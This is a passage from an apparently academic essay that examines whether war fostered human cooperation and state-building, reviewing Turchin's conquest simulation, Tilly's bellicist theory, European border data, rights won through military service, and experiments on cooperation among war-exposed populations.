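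Turkana men may also be acting out of self-interest. A man who runs away endangers those beside him, which gives them a reason to beat him. The large raids bring in an average of 11 cattle per participant, so many of the men may be cooperating without being altruists.

Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, has a similar doubt about the whole theory. He accepts that cultural groups compete, but not that people follow their group's customs as uncritically as the theory's models assume. He argues that people judge rules and reshape them to their advantage where they can. When a group is in conflict with its neighbours, a rule that protects the group usually protects its members too. On this view, as on Sumner's, danger alone would be enough for people to adopt good institutions, without any rival group having to fail.

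If selection between groups shaped cooperation, people should be less willing to help strangers whose customs are less like their own. Handley and Mathew tested this prediction by interviewing people about 16 imagined situations, such as an injured stranger needing help to reach a hospital. When the cultural difference between two groups rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that someone endorsed helping fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding were the strongest predictor of whether people endorsed helping.

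This fits the theory, but Handley and Mathew compared groups at a single time and did not observe customs spreading. Hostility could have come before the cultural differences, since peoples at war have fewer opportunities to learn from each other. Geographical distance had no significant effect of its own, but it was so closely correlated with cultural difference (0.93) that their effects are hard to separate. In one exception, which supports Smith, the Rendille, a small and militarily weak people, were more willing to help the stronger Samburu than to help another Rendille clan. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have worked out this policy by discussion.

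### A simulation of conquest

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) moves the argument from clans to empires. Its simulation covers Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE and divides the land into squares of 100 by 100 km. At the start, every square with farming is an independent state. Its community may have "ultrasocial" traits, meaning norms and institutions that help very large groups hold together, such as professional bureaucracies, schools for officials and religions that unite several peoples.

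These institutions are costly, so communities lose them much more easily than they gain them. If the yearly chance of gaining one is μ₀₁ and the chance of losing one is μ₁₀, then without war the share of communities that have it settles at

μ₀₁/(μ₀₁ + μ₁₀).

If communities were 19 times as likely to lose an institution as to gain it, for example, only 5% would have it.

Every year, squares on a border get a chance to attack a neighbour. A state's power is 1 + β*US*, where *S* is its number of squares, *U* is the average number of institutions per square, and β sets how much institutions count in war. The defender gets a bonus for high ground. The attack succeeds with probability

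(*P*att − *P*def)/(*P*att + *P*def),

where *P*att and *P*def are the powers of the two sides, and it always fails if the attacker is weaker. Let β be 1, and suppose a state of ten squares with three institutions each attacks a state of ten lowland squares with one each. Their powers are 31 and 11, so the attack succeeds 48% of the time, and the attacker annexes the square.

What happens next depends on military technology. Turchin and colleagues place innovations such as chariots, mounted archery and heavy cavalry in the squares that border the Eurasian steppe, the grassland from which horse-riding nomads raided farming societies. The innovations spread from square to square at random, whether or not there is a war, and no community ever loses them. They do not help either side win, because they are not part of the formula for power. They only make it likelier that an annexed square will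 lose its own traits and take on those of the victor. The probability of this is

ε_min + (ε_max − ε_min)*M* − γ₁*E*,

where *M* is the share of the innovations that the attacking square has and *E* is the height of the defeated one. The probability is therefore ε_min for an attacker with none of the innovations and ε_max for one with all of them, less an allowance for mountains, whose people are harder to control.

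Turchin and colleagues call this step "ethnocide". The term covers religious conversion, a change of language and the replacement of a literate elite, but also expulsion and genocide. They point out that killing is not essential when people can learn the victor's customs. The simulation treats every form of ethnocide the same way, replacing the defeated square's list of institutions with a copy of the victor's, including any gaps. Because killing and conversion produce the same map, the simulation cannot show how often each happened.

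In the model, selection acts almost entirely through this step. A state's power depends on the total number of institutions in all its squares, so annexing a square with none adds no power. It also makes the state more likely to break up, because that risk rises with the state's size and falls with its average number of institutions per square. Conquest therefore builds a lasting empire only if the defeated come to resemble the victors or disappear.

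### How well the simulation fits

Turchin and colleagues compared the simulation with historical maps, at 100-year intervals, of every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. For each of the 2,647 farming squares, they counted how often it lay inside such a state in each of three millennia, giving 7,941 data points. The full model explained 65% of the variance, and they then ran it with parts switched off.

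| Share of variance explained | 1500–500 BCE | 500 BCE–500 CE | 500–1500 CE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Mountains have no effect | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Technology has no effect on the fate of the losers | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Technology starts in random places | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

In the third version of the model, states still fight and annex each other, but the fate of the losers no longer depends on technology. This version explains only 16% of the variance and no longer predicts that the first large states appear near the steppe, in Mesopotamia, Egypt and northern China.

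The fit is impressive for a model with 12 parameters, only four of which matter much. The model explains 65% of the variance under favourable settings, and about half or more over a broad range of settings. The number of data points overstates the strength of the test, because neighbouring squares often belonged to the same empire and so are not independent. Turchin and colleagues also ran regressions that allow for this, and distance from the steppe was still the strongest predictor of where large states appeared. Together with elevation and how long a place had been farmed, it explained 42% of the variance.

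The maps record the size of states, not their bureaucracies or schools, so the model's fit to them is only indirect evidence that institutions spread as it assumes. In the simulation, a community can copy its neighbours' weapons in peacetime but acquires a neighbour's institutions only if that neighbour conquers it. A model in which threatened rulers copied a neighbour's tax system might produce a similar map. Turchin does not dismiss that possibility; *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution* (2021), which he wrote with Sergey Gavrilets, lists cultural exchange and selective imitation alongside war as ways in which states change one another.

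### The Seshat tests

A later study, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), used more direct information about past societies. It tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes taken from the main theories of how complex societies arose. Its data came from Seshat, a databank in which researchers code historical evidence as variables. The study used over 100 variables for 373 societies between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE, according to *The Seshat project helps to single out those theories on socio-political evolution*, an announcement by the Complexity Science Hub, where Turchin works. The best model combined rising farm productivity with new military technologies, above all cavalry and iron weapons in the first millennium BCE. After each major breakthrough, the largest societies grew quickly and then levelled off.

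Neither test measures war directly. The first uses the spread of horse-related technology as a proxy for war's intensity, and the second uses military technology as a predictor. Horses might also have enlarged states by carrying messages and officials, and iron also makes ploughs and axes. Large states might also have been better able to afford cavalry. Turchin and colleagues partly answer this last point by arguing that horse warfare began beside the steppe because wild horses lived there. Large states therefore did not determine where it began, though they may have affected how quickly others adopted it.

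Another difficulty is that weapons, harvests and states all tended to grow over these 10,000 years, so they would be correlated even if none caused the others. The 2022 study reduces this problem with a dynamical model, which follows how societies change over time instead of only comparing their levels. The maps also help, because the simulation predicts where large states were within each millennium, which a general upward trend cannot explain. But neither method rules out some other cause that reached the same places at about the same time.

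The databank relies on sparse records for early societies, and a society without surviving tax lists may still have collected taxes. If coders too often mark an institution as absent rather than unknown, it will seem to appear later than it did, which could reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Some of the more than 100,000 combinations will also fit well by luck, so it would help to test the best-fitting one on new cases. The Americas would be a good place to start, because the Inca built a large empire without horses or iron weapons.

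In his book *The Great Holocene Transformation*, Turchin (2025) brings these results together to defend the theory, arguing that competition between societies made them larger and gave them more sophisticated institutions. In a February 2026 chapter, *Multilevel Selection in Cultural Macroevolution*, he concludes that the evidence substantially supports the theory's main predictions. The chapter reviews the book's results, so it should not count as a separate confirmation.

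### Large states and willing members

Even if conquest did spread the institutions of large states, those institutions may not have made people more cooperative. In a public debate about war and social complexity, Turchin defined cooperation as contributing to the common good at a personal cost, which he said is also known as altruism. But his evidence is mostly about how large and complex societies were. A king who drafts peasants and hangs deserters can raise a large army even if none of the soldiers are altruists, because the threat of hanging works like the fine in the herd example.

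The simulation cannot distinguish a bureaucracy that feeds people in a famine from one that only extracts tribute from them, because both add to a state's power. Seshat's measures cannot distinguish them either, because a society can have many subjects and keep extensive records while treating most people badly.

Turchin accepts part of this objection. In the 2025 book he argues that competition between societies produced oppression and inequality as well as institutions that improve welfare. In *What is society?*, an article from July 2026, he defines a society by sustained cooperation but writes that states depend on cohesion "particularly among elites". This emphasis on elites makes the theory easier to defend, because a few thousand nobles and officials who trust one another can hold down millions of peasants. But the claim is then much narrower. War may have favoured cooperation among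 rulers and a mixture of cooperation and submission among everyone else.

The theory has a stronger case where people served willingly. Turchin gives the example of a volunteer who joins the army after an attack on his country, although one more soldier will hardly change the outcome. He thinks people do such things because of feelings and beliefs about what is right, not because they have calculated that they will benefit. That is plausible, but a map of empires doesn't show how many soldiers were volunteers.

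### Whether war will abolish itself

Turchin also draws a hopeful conclusion from the theory, that war "will eventually put itself out of business". In the debate he argued that war pushed societies to grow, that large states suppressed murder and banditry at home, and that each step widened the circle of people who counted as fellow humans. He thinks pressure from mounted nomads encouraged the rise of world religions, which let different peoples cooperate in one empire. The circle still excluded nonbelievers. In his example, a Muslim could enslave a nonbeliever but not another Muslim. He thinks the circle is now widening to include all of humanity. The historian Ian Morris has made a related argument that conquest made people safer.

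A reader of Turchin's text asked what would hold humanity together once no enemy was left. Turchin called this a very good point and said he did not know. He hopes that people who have learned to think of all humans as "us" will cooperate at least enough to prevent wars.

Turchin's own simulation gives a reason to doubt it. If one state ruled every square, there would be no borders, and so no attacks. Nothing would offset the steady loss of costly institutions, and their share would fall towards μ₀₁/(μ₀₁ + μ₁₀). The largest states with the fewest institutions are the most likely to break up, so the world state would eventually collapse and the wars would start again. The simulation leaves out anything people might do to keep a peace they valued, so this is not a forecast. But it means that permanent peace has to come from something other than the mechanism Turchin uses to explain large states.

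Another reader objected that groups define themselves partly by whom they exclude, and that conquering a country is very expensive now that insurgents have machine guns and rockets. Turchin answered that the long decline of violence supports his optimism. But he argued that pacifist societies lose to warlike ones, so war will end only if people build global institutions that prevent it and punish those who start it.

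He argues that war drove the growth of societies, but he denies that this makes war desirable and would like other kinds of competition to replace it. Some already exist. Badly run companies go bankrupt, and people leave badly run countries for better ones if the border is open. Bankruptcy and emigration can both weaken bad institutions without anyone being conquered.

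## Whether war made the European state and won rights for those who fought

A king can raise an army without altruists by hanging deserters, but he still needs officials who can collect the money to feed and pay it. The American sociologist Charles Tilly thought that European states grew out of this need more than out of anyone's plan. In 1975 he wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war", which is the best-known statement of bellicist theory, the view that war and preparation for war built the modern state. The theory also offers a reason why rulers gave some of their subjects rights in return.

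### War, taxes and officials

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly 1985) starts with rulers who fight to hold off rivals and to enjoy power over a larger territory. A ruler can pay for a war by plundering or selling his possessions, but in the long run he needs regular taxes and willing lenders. To raise taxes, he needs collectors, accountants and courts. He also has to disarm or buy off the local lords, who might otherwise keep the revenue or lead a revolt. The offices remain after the war, although the rulers who created them did not intend to build a national state and mostly did not foresee one.

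French war borrowing grew quickly. In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5% to continue his war with Charles V. The national debt reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion by 1715, or roughly 18 years of royal revenue. Taxes also rose in wartime and seldom fell all the way back afterwards. In Britain, taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

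Tilly thought that the more an activity cost relative to a ruler's resources, the larger the organisation it left behind. Prussia had a small population and tried to match the armies of much larger neighbours, so it built an immense bureaucracy. England had a richer, more commercial economy and could raise much of its revenue from customs and excise, which are cheaper to collect than land taxes, so it needed only a relatively small tax administration despite its wars.

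The claim that more war produced more state is a simplification. A 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that it fits Tilly's early work but not his 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*. In the book, rulers took different routes depending on the resources they could get. Prussia relied heavily on coercion, city-states relied on capital, and France combined the two. The routes eventually converged on the national state.

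### The protection racket

Tilly defines a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. By that standard, he argues, many governments have run protection rackets, because the dangers they guarded against were imaginary or of their own making.

He borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. Suppose a prince can hold off foreign enemies and control his subjects for 50 million pounds, but collects 75 million in taxes to do so. He keeps the other 25 million as tribute. A merchant who pays 10 pounds of that tax may still gain 5 pounds relative to foreign competitors who pay their own princes 15 for the same access to markets, because his protection is cheaper than theirs.

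Tribute also gives someone a reason to collect the fine on shirkers in the herd example, since Tilly's prince keeps the surplus. His subjects pay and serve because refusing would hurt them more, so their cooperation is a by-product of coercion. It may not be cooperation in the sense used here, which requires some benefit to the group. Villagers benefit when they pay for defence against raiders, but if their own king started the war to win a second throne, they might have been better off had nobody paid.

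Tilly does not claim that governments rest on force alone, and he allows that some people find a government's other services worth the burden it imposes. When ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which limited what rulers could do later. Rebels achieved more if part of the ruling class joined them. The gentry's mobilisation against Charles I, for example, changed English political institutions far more than any rebellion under the Tudors.

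Tilly wrote that the essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", so any test of the theory has to come from elsewhere.

### Elimination and change from within

Bellicist theory combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that war eliminated weak states. Tilly thought that before the twentieth century, any state that neglected war was likely to disappear. This is between-group selection, and it resembles Turchin's account of empires. The second is that the surviving states changed from within as their rulers prepared for war. Schenoni, in *Bringing War Back In* (2024), quotes Tilly's 1975 remark that "preparation for war has been the great state building activity".

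The second claim could be true even if no state ever disappeared, because a threatened ruler can copy a stronger one, as Peter the Great did when he rebuilt Russia on Dutch models. Borders are therefore good evidence for the first claim but provide little evidence about the second, as with Turchin's maps.

### Counting states and measuring territory

In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), the political scientist Scott Abramson tested the first claim by tracing every European state between 1100 and 1790. He counted a unit as a state if it was free of foreign occupation, could tax, and had a single executive. This definition includes free cities, prince-bishoprics and some very small counties. Nassau, for instance, counts as one state in 1160, becomes two when a pair of brothers divide it in 1255, and splits further in 1303.

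The average state more than doubled in size between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometres, as bellicist theory predicts. But a few very large states account for the increase. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly smaller than modern Malta.

Larger states were also more likely to disappear. Among states that had lasted 100 years, those at the 75th percentile of size were about a third less likely to survive the next period than those at the 25th. Abramson found no significant change in this relationship during the centuries when siege artillery, new fortifications and professional armies made war more expensive.

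His explanation is that money could buy soldiers. In the fifteenth century, Venice had 60% more revenue than France and more than twice as much as England, and a rich city could hire a mercenary commander and his men for a season. Towns also formed leagues, but these had free-rider problems. The Hanseatic League could not make all its members join a war against Denmark in 1360. The Swabian League could raise more than 12,000 infantry, but its army lost at Döffingen in 1388 partly because about forty commissioners had to agree on its movements in battle.

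Small states lasted longest in the band of commercial towns from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy. Outside that band, the number of states began to fall in the early fifteenth century, and their average size began to rise in the early sixteenth.

Small states might also have been good for trade, so this pattern alone does not show that trade kept states small. Abramson therefore used random variation in the climate, which no ruler could control and which affected towns by making some areas better at growing cereals and so at feeding a large population. Areas where this led to more towns also had smaller and more numerous states. The method works only if the climate affected the size of states through towns alone. It would give the wrong answer if good harvests also helped small states survive in another way, perhaps by making their farmers easier to tax.

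Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, used Abramson's border data but found much more support for Tilly. They matched border changes, measured at five-year intervals from 1490 to 1790, to 346 wars between states. They counted a territorial gain as war-related only if it came during or immediately after a war in which the states gaining and losing the territory fought on opposite sides.

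They also measured something different. If *s* is a state's share of all the territory, their index of concentration is

Σ*s*²,

which is the probability that two places picked at random belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, although the number of states fell only from 263 to 215.

Both studies can be right, as a hypothetical continent shows. Suppose it starts with ten states of equal size, so the index is 0.10. Later, one state holds half the land, and fifty others hold 1% each. There are now about five times as many states, and the typical one is a tenth as large as before. Yet the index has risen to 0.255, because one state holds half the land.

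Counting states is the better way to tell whether a small state could survive. Giving large states more weight makes sense when asking what sort of state most people lived in, but area is a crude measure of population because the small states of Italy and the Rhineland were densely populated.

### How much of the growth came from war

Cederman and colleagues examined in detail how four great powers gained territory. Prussia and Russia gained most of their new land through war. The Habsburgs gained much of their early territory through marriage, but later conquered large areas from the Ottomans. France gained slightly more territory peacefully than by fighting.

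The strongest evidence comes from more than three million observations of pairs of states. The larger state in a pair tended to gain territory from the smaller, and gained it much faster in wartime. States that had already won a lot of land through war went on to win more, and most of this effect remained when Cederman and colleagues compared each pair only with itself at other times.

The results were weaker when the researchers compared each state with its own past. They could no longer tell whether earlier conquests led to later ones, and earlier losses did not clearly predict further losses.

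Cederman and colleagues agree with Abramson that large states disappeared more often overall. But they find this pattern held only in peacetime, when a state could disappear through a dynastic union. In wartime, small states were far more likely to disappear.

War therefore moved much land to states that were already large and warlike, but it did not eliminate most small states before 1790. Tilly estimated that the number of European states fell from about 200 in 1500 to as few as 25 in 1918. If 215 were left in 1790, most of the elimination must have happened after the French Revolution. The Napoleonic Wars raised the index sharply, and it stayed above 0.3 for the rest of the nineteenth century. It had fallen to 0.17 by the end of the twentieth, after empires and then the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Cederman and colleagues suggest nationalism and norms against conquest as reasons,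 and accept that Tilly's theory does not explain the index's decline.

They also accept that their data cannot settle cause and effect, because war leads to expansion and expansion also leads to war. The data may be biased in some ways against Tilly's argument, since a weak state that gave up land under threat is counted as having lost it peacefully.

### What rulers learned from the church

Rulers also had sources of organisation other than war. In *Sacred Foundations* (2023), the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse argues that the medieval church was both a rival to kings and a model for them. The church had courts, taxes, written records and trained administrators, and kings borrowed its methods and employed its clergy. Popes also worked to keep the Holy Roman Empire weak, which helped leave Germany and Italy divided.

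Much of this happened before the expensive armies that Tilly emphasised. If Grzymala-Busse is right, war may explain why rulers later enlarged their courts and tax offices, but not where rulers got the designs for them. Her account also offers a different reason for the small states in Abramson's central band, many of which lay in lands that popes and emperors had fought over. The two explanations are compatible, since towns could more easily buy or seize their independence from a weak emperor.

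### Victory and defeat in Latin America

Latin American states also fought wars in the nineteenth century, but most did not become strong. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), the sociologist Miguel Centeno explained that the wars were limited and that governments paid for them with customs duties and foreign loans instead of building the machinery to tax incomes. Tilly's sequence therefore stopped at the step where a ruler has to extract resources from his own people.

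Tilly had noticed something similar in countries that won independence in the twentieth century. European rulers had built their armies through long struggles with their subjects, which forced them to make concessions. New governments that received weapons and training from a great power did not need to make such concessions, so their armies could overshadow every other institution in the country.

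Schenoni replies that scholars have looked at how much states fought and overlooked who won. In the 1850s, Paraguay had a stable government with well-regarded schools, while Buenos Aires refused to accept Argentina's constitution. Paraguay then lost the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–1870) to Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay. By the end of the century, Argentina had a dense railway network and twice Paraguay's literacy rate. Most of the gap opened in the decades after the war.

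Schenoni argues that every state builds up its army and bureaucracy for a serious war, but whether those gains last depends on the outcome. Victory makes the politicians and officers who ran the war popular enough to continue strengthening the state. Defeat discredits them, and power passes to people who had opposed the war effort and the stronger state that went with it. He points out that the winners of the nineteenth-century wars now rank near the top of Latin American states by capacity, and the losers near the bottom. He notes that even Centeno had written that war virtually destroyed the state in Peru, Mexico and Paraguay, and enlarged the government in Argentina and Brazil.

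This is a useful correction to Tilly, because it explains how war can shape states that survive. But it rests on a few wars, and it holds only if luck partly decided their outcomes, since otherwise the winners may have had better prospects from the start. Paraguay fought two much larger countries and lost so many people that it might have declined even if nobody had blamed the state.

West Germany and Japan also recovered quickly after 1945. Schenoni attributes this to the Cold War, which put both countries on the front line of a new conflict, with the victor's support. That is plausible, but the theory becomes harder to refute if a later threat can be used to explain any loser's recovery.

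### What soldiers could bargain for

In early modern Europe, people with money had the most bargaining power. A king who needed credit and taxes had to listen to merchants and landowners, who were the best represented in assemblies and courts. The king could take most of what a ploughman had to offer, so a ploughman had little bargaining power unless the king needed him to fight.

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced the military participation ratio, the share of a population that takes part in war, and argued that societies with a high ratio tend to be more equal. He reasoned that rulers who depend on many fighters have to treat them well, but when war depends on a few men with expensive horses and armour, those men can dominate everyone else. He did not expect participation to bring equality everywhere, because equality also depended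 on how easily rulers could suppress a revolt.

A simple inequality shows why the size of the army might matter. Suppose a ruler needs *N* soldiers and can hire or compel them at a cost of *w* each. Alternatively, he can win their willing service by granting their class political rights, which costs him and his allies *R* in lost power and higher taxes. He does better by granting the rights if

*R* < *wN*.

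Granting rights costs a ruler roughly the same amount, *R*, however many men serve, but the total cost of hiring or compelling them rises by *w* with each man. If *w* is 10 and *R* is 1 million, a ruler who needs 50,000 men will hire them for 500,000, while one who needs 500,000 men will grant the rights rather than spend 5 million. Anything that makes soldiers cheaper to replace or control, including machines, makes rulers less likely to grant rights.

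In *Forged Through Fire* (2017), John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argue that states sometimes granted political rights in exchange for military service. They begin with Athens and the Roman Republic, where citizens fought and had some say in government. Gunpowder later made large infantry armies useful, but ordinary soldiers did not get the vote for centuries because monarchs and landowners kept control of the money and the men. The exchange became widespread only when industrial states had to mobilise whole populations.

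Revolutionary France made an early offer of political rights to men who fought. In *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere*, Tilly describes the new republic in the spring of 1793, at war with six foreign powers and with rebels at home. A heavy defeat by the Austrians in March led to calls for a larger army. A constitution drawn up that summer promised the vote to nearly all men, but it never took effect. The constitution of 1795 restricted the vote to taxpayers, with an exception for men who had fought in a campaign for the Republic. Napoleon then conscripted men on a huge scale while giving them elections that decided very little. His soldiers were numerous enough to demand more, but his police and record of victories put him in a strong position to refuse.

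### Britain in 1918

The British reform of 1918 is one of the best cases for a bargain of rights in return for military service. Before the First World War, roughly four in ten men could not vote, often because they did not meet property or residence rules. Soldiers sent abroad risked losing their vote because they no longer lived at home. Parliament gave the vote to almost all men of 21 and over, and to men who had turned 19 on war service. It took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years.

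The last two provisions resemble the private prize and the fine in the herd example. But they came too late to explain why men had enlisted, and the state had been conscripting men since 1916. They look more like a reward for service than a concession Parliament had to make to get men to serve.

Governments also had other reasons to widen the vote. Britain had extended it in 1832, 1867 and 1884 without a mass army, and the revolution in Russia had just shown what could happen to a government that lost control of its soldiers and workers. Prussian men had long owed military service, but the voting system gave most weight to the rich. The Kaiser promised reform in 1917, but the system lasted until defeat and revolution ended it in 1918. The threat of revolt may therefore have done as much to widen the vote as gratitude for service, which fits Tilly's remarks on resistance.

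Women's suffrage fits the bargain less well. British women over 30 gained the vote in 1918 if they or their husbands met a modest property qualification. Many of the women who had made shells were under 30 and had to wait until 1928. New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893, in peacetime. France fought through the whole of the First World War but did not give women the vote until 1944.

### Sparta's helots

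Ancient Sparta is a clear case of military service without equality. The helots were an unfree population who farmed the land for Spartan citizens. According to the Greek historian Herodotus, each of the 5,000 Spartan citizens at the battle of Plataea in 479 BCE had seven helots with him. That would make 35,000 helots, mostly attendants and light-armed troops, and they remained unfree after the campaign.

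Thucydides, another Greek historian, tells a darker story in which the Spartans invited the helots who had served best in war to come forward and claim their freedom. They chose about 2,000, crowned them with garlands, and then secretly killed them, because they thought the men bold enough to claim freedom first would be the most likely to rebel. Some historians doubt that this happened, but Thucydides thought it fitted a state that organised much of its life around guarding against helots.

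Andreski's second condition explains why the helots gained so little. Spartan citizens trained for war throughout their adult lives and could usually crush a revolt, so *w* was low even though *N* was large.

The terms improved when Sparta was desperate. It freed 700 helots who had fought as heavy infantry under the general Brasidas, though it did not make them full citizens. When a Theban army invaded in the winter of 370–369 BCE, Sparta offered freedom to any helot who enlisted. The historian Xenophon writes that more than 6,000 came forward, enough to frighten the Spartans. Sparta was still freeing individual volunteers rather than giving rights to helots as a class. The Thebans liberated the helots of Messenia by taking the region from Sparta.

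### Who was left out of the bargain

Service brought much less to people whose political support the government did not need. More than a million Indian soldiers and labourers served overseas for Britain in the First World War. In 1919, one new law gave the vote to a small minority of Indians, mostly property owners, and another extended wartime powers to detain people without trial. Black Americans fought for the United States in the same war, but southern states kept most of their Black residents from voting until the 1960s.

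A government could even give rights to one group while taking them from another. In 1917, Canada gave the vote to the wives, mothers and sisters of soldiers serving overseas. The same law took it away from many naturalised citizens born in enemy countries. The government expected soldiers' relatives to support conscription and the immigrants to oppose it, and the law helped it win the election that December.

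Conquest could also spare rulers from bargaining at home. Cederman and colleagues note that during the Thirty Years' War, Sweden took so much from the German territories it occupied that it hardly had to raise taxes on its own people. Prussia later followed the same strategy, most profitably in Silesia, a rich province it seized from the Habsburgs.

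## Whom people treat better after living through war

Researchers have questioned tens of thousands of people who lived through recent wars and have tested how some of them share money. Their results help assess Sumner's claim that danger makes people cooperate within their group and despise everyone outside it.

### Sixteen studies together

In *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data from 16 studies. Fifteen covered seven countries, including Sierra Leone, Uganda, Burundi and Nepal, and the other used a survey of 35 countries in Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia.

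Each study compared people who had suffered more violence with people who had suffered less. In Sierra Leone, researchers asked more than 10,000 households whether the civil war had killed, injured or displaced any of their members, and 44% of respondents said it had killed someone. Some studies in Uganda compared young people whom rebels had forcibly recruited with others of the same age. Other studies recorded attacks on whole communities. Bauer and colleagues converted all these measures of violence to yes or no and expressed the effects in standard deviations.

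| Outcome | Effect of exposure to war |
|---|---|
| All outcomes combined | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| Leading or taking part in community work | 0.16 to 0.17 |
| Belonging to local groups | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Trust | −0.04 to 0.00 |
| Voting | −0.01 to 0.02 |
| Generosity and cooperation in games | 0.17 to 0.18 |
| The same, toward the player's own group | 0.24 to 0.25 |
| The same, toward outsiders | 0.04 |

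The ranges come from two methods of averaging. One assumes war has the same effect everywhere. The other is more realistic because it allows the effect to vary, and it gives only marginally significant results for community work and local groups.

The combined effect is small. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person exposed to war scores higher than about 53% of unexposed people. For games played with members of their own group, the figure is about 60%. The effect on how people treat outsiders is too small to distinguish from zero, but this result rests on only four estimates, and in most of the studies the outsiders did not belong to the enemy's side.

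### Equal shares in Georgia and Sierra Leone

In *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases*, an experiment included in the pooled analysis, Bauer, Cassar and colleagues (2014) used these games to test 543 children aged 3 to 12 in Georgia, six months after the country's week-long war with Russia in 2008. They also tested 586 adults in 21 villages in Sierra Leone, eight years after the civil war there. The most affected children had seen fighting or its effects and were still displaced from their homes. The most affected adults came from households where the war had killed someone and injured someone.

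Each person chose between two ways of dividing tokens with an anonymous partner. In Sierra Leone the tokens were worth cash, with ten equal to about a day's average income. The children exchanged theirs for sweets, pencils and small toys.

| | Equal choice (self, partner) | Unequal choice (self, partner) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Game, Georgia | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Sharing Game, Sierra Leone | 10, 10 | 15, 5 |
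| Envy Game, Georgia | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Envy Game, Sierra Leone | 10, 10 | 13, 16 |

The equal choice always leaves the chooser with fewer tokens. It gives the partner more in the Sharing Game, but in the Envy Game the partner loses even more than the chooser does. Some people were paired with someone from their own classroom or village and others with someone from another Georgian school or a distant village, so nobody was paired with an enemy.

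When their partners were from their own group, the people most affected by war chose equality more often than the least affected in all four comparisons. The figures are for children aged 7 to 12 in Georgia and adults in Sierra Leone who were between 7 and about 20 during the war.

| Share making the equal choice with their own group | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Game, Georgia | 49% | 68% |
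| Sharing Game, Sierra Leone | 32% | 57% |
| Envy Game, Georgia | 25% | 58% |
| Envy Game, Sierra Leone | 16% | 43% |

The differences in the Envy Game are statistically significant, while those in the Sharing Game narrowly miss the usual threshold. The Sierra Leone figures come from only 58 people. Sharing with outsiders did not increase in either country. It fell from 51% to 32% among the Georgian children, though that drop could be due to chance.

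Exposure to war had no measurable effect on Georgian children under 7. Among Sierra Leoneans who were over 20 during the war, it raised the share of equal choices within the village by 17 percentage points in the Sharing Game but only 4 in the Envy Game. The upper age limit is approximate, because it comes from Sierra Leone alone and a limit of 21 fits almost as well.

The Envy Game makes it hard to call the result altruism. A displaced child who chose equality with a classmate gave up one prize and left the classmate with two fewer. Displaced children made this choice more often with classmates than with outsiders, so the outsiders ended up with more. Among unaffected children, 41% were generous to classmates in both games, sharing equally in the first and letting a classmate have more in the second, compared with 34% of displaced children, a difference that was not significant. Only 9%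 of unaffected children chose equality both times, compared with 34% of displaced children.

Bauer and colleagues suggest that equality may still benefit the group later by preventing quarrels and so keeping the group large enough to defend itself. One Georgian girl explained her choice by saying that people sometimes fight when one has more than another. The experiment did not test whether equal shares prevent fights. The equal choice in the Envy Game makes both people poorer, so it is cooperation only if it benefits the group later.

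### Hosts who had been victims

Liberians had a chance to help outsiders in a much more demanding way, by housing refugees. In 2010 and 2011, more than 150,000 people fled from Côte d'Ivoire to eastern Liberia, which had been through its own civil war. In *Violence, Empathy and Altruism*, Hartman and Morse (2020) surveyed about 1,500 Liberians in 64 villages. Each additional act of violence a person had experienced was associated with 5.6 more refugee-months of hosting (one refugee-month is one refugee housed for a month).

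People who host more refugees are more likely to host some from another ethnic group, even if they have no wish to. The share of guests from other groups is therefore a better test of bias, and it changed much less. Each act of violence was associated with a 1 percentage point increase in the share of families from another ethnic group and in the share of Muslim families. When choosing between hypothetical refugees, respondents overall were still 15% less likely to choose one of a different religion. This bias was significantly weaker among those whom the researchers had first asked to think about their own experience of violence and flight.

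Hartman and Morse attribute the hosting to empathy, but they surveyed people after the refugees had arrived, when hosts could have been reinterpreting what they had done. Peisakhin, Stoop and van der Windt (2024) avoided this problem in *Who Hosts?* by surveying 1,504 households in the Democratic Republic of the Congo before displaced people reached their villages. Village chiefs then reported which households took people in, and 24% did over the next ten months. The most empathetic respondents were 20 percentage points likelier to host than the least empathetic. Ethnicity made no difference, though most of the displaced belonged to the same ethnic group as their hosts.

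The study gives only limited support to the idea that violence had made people empathetic. Asking respondents to imagine being displaced also had no effect on whether they hosted anyone about four months later, so the change Hartman and Morse produced with a similar reminder may not last. Peisakhin and colleagues also cite research in Lebanon that found no sign that people who had experienced violence saw Syrian refugees more favourably.

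### Rivals and other outsiders

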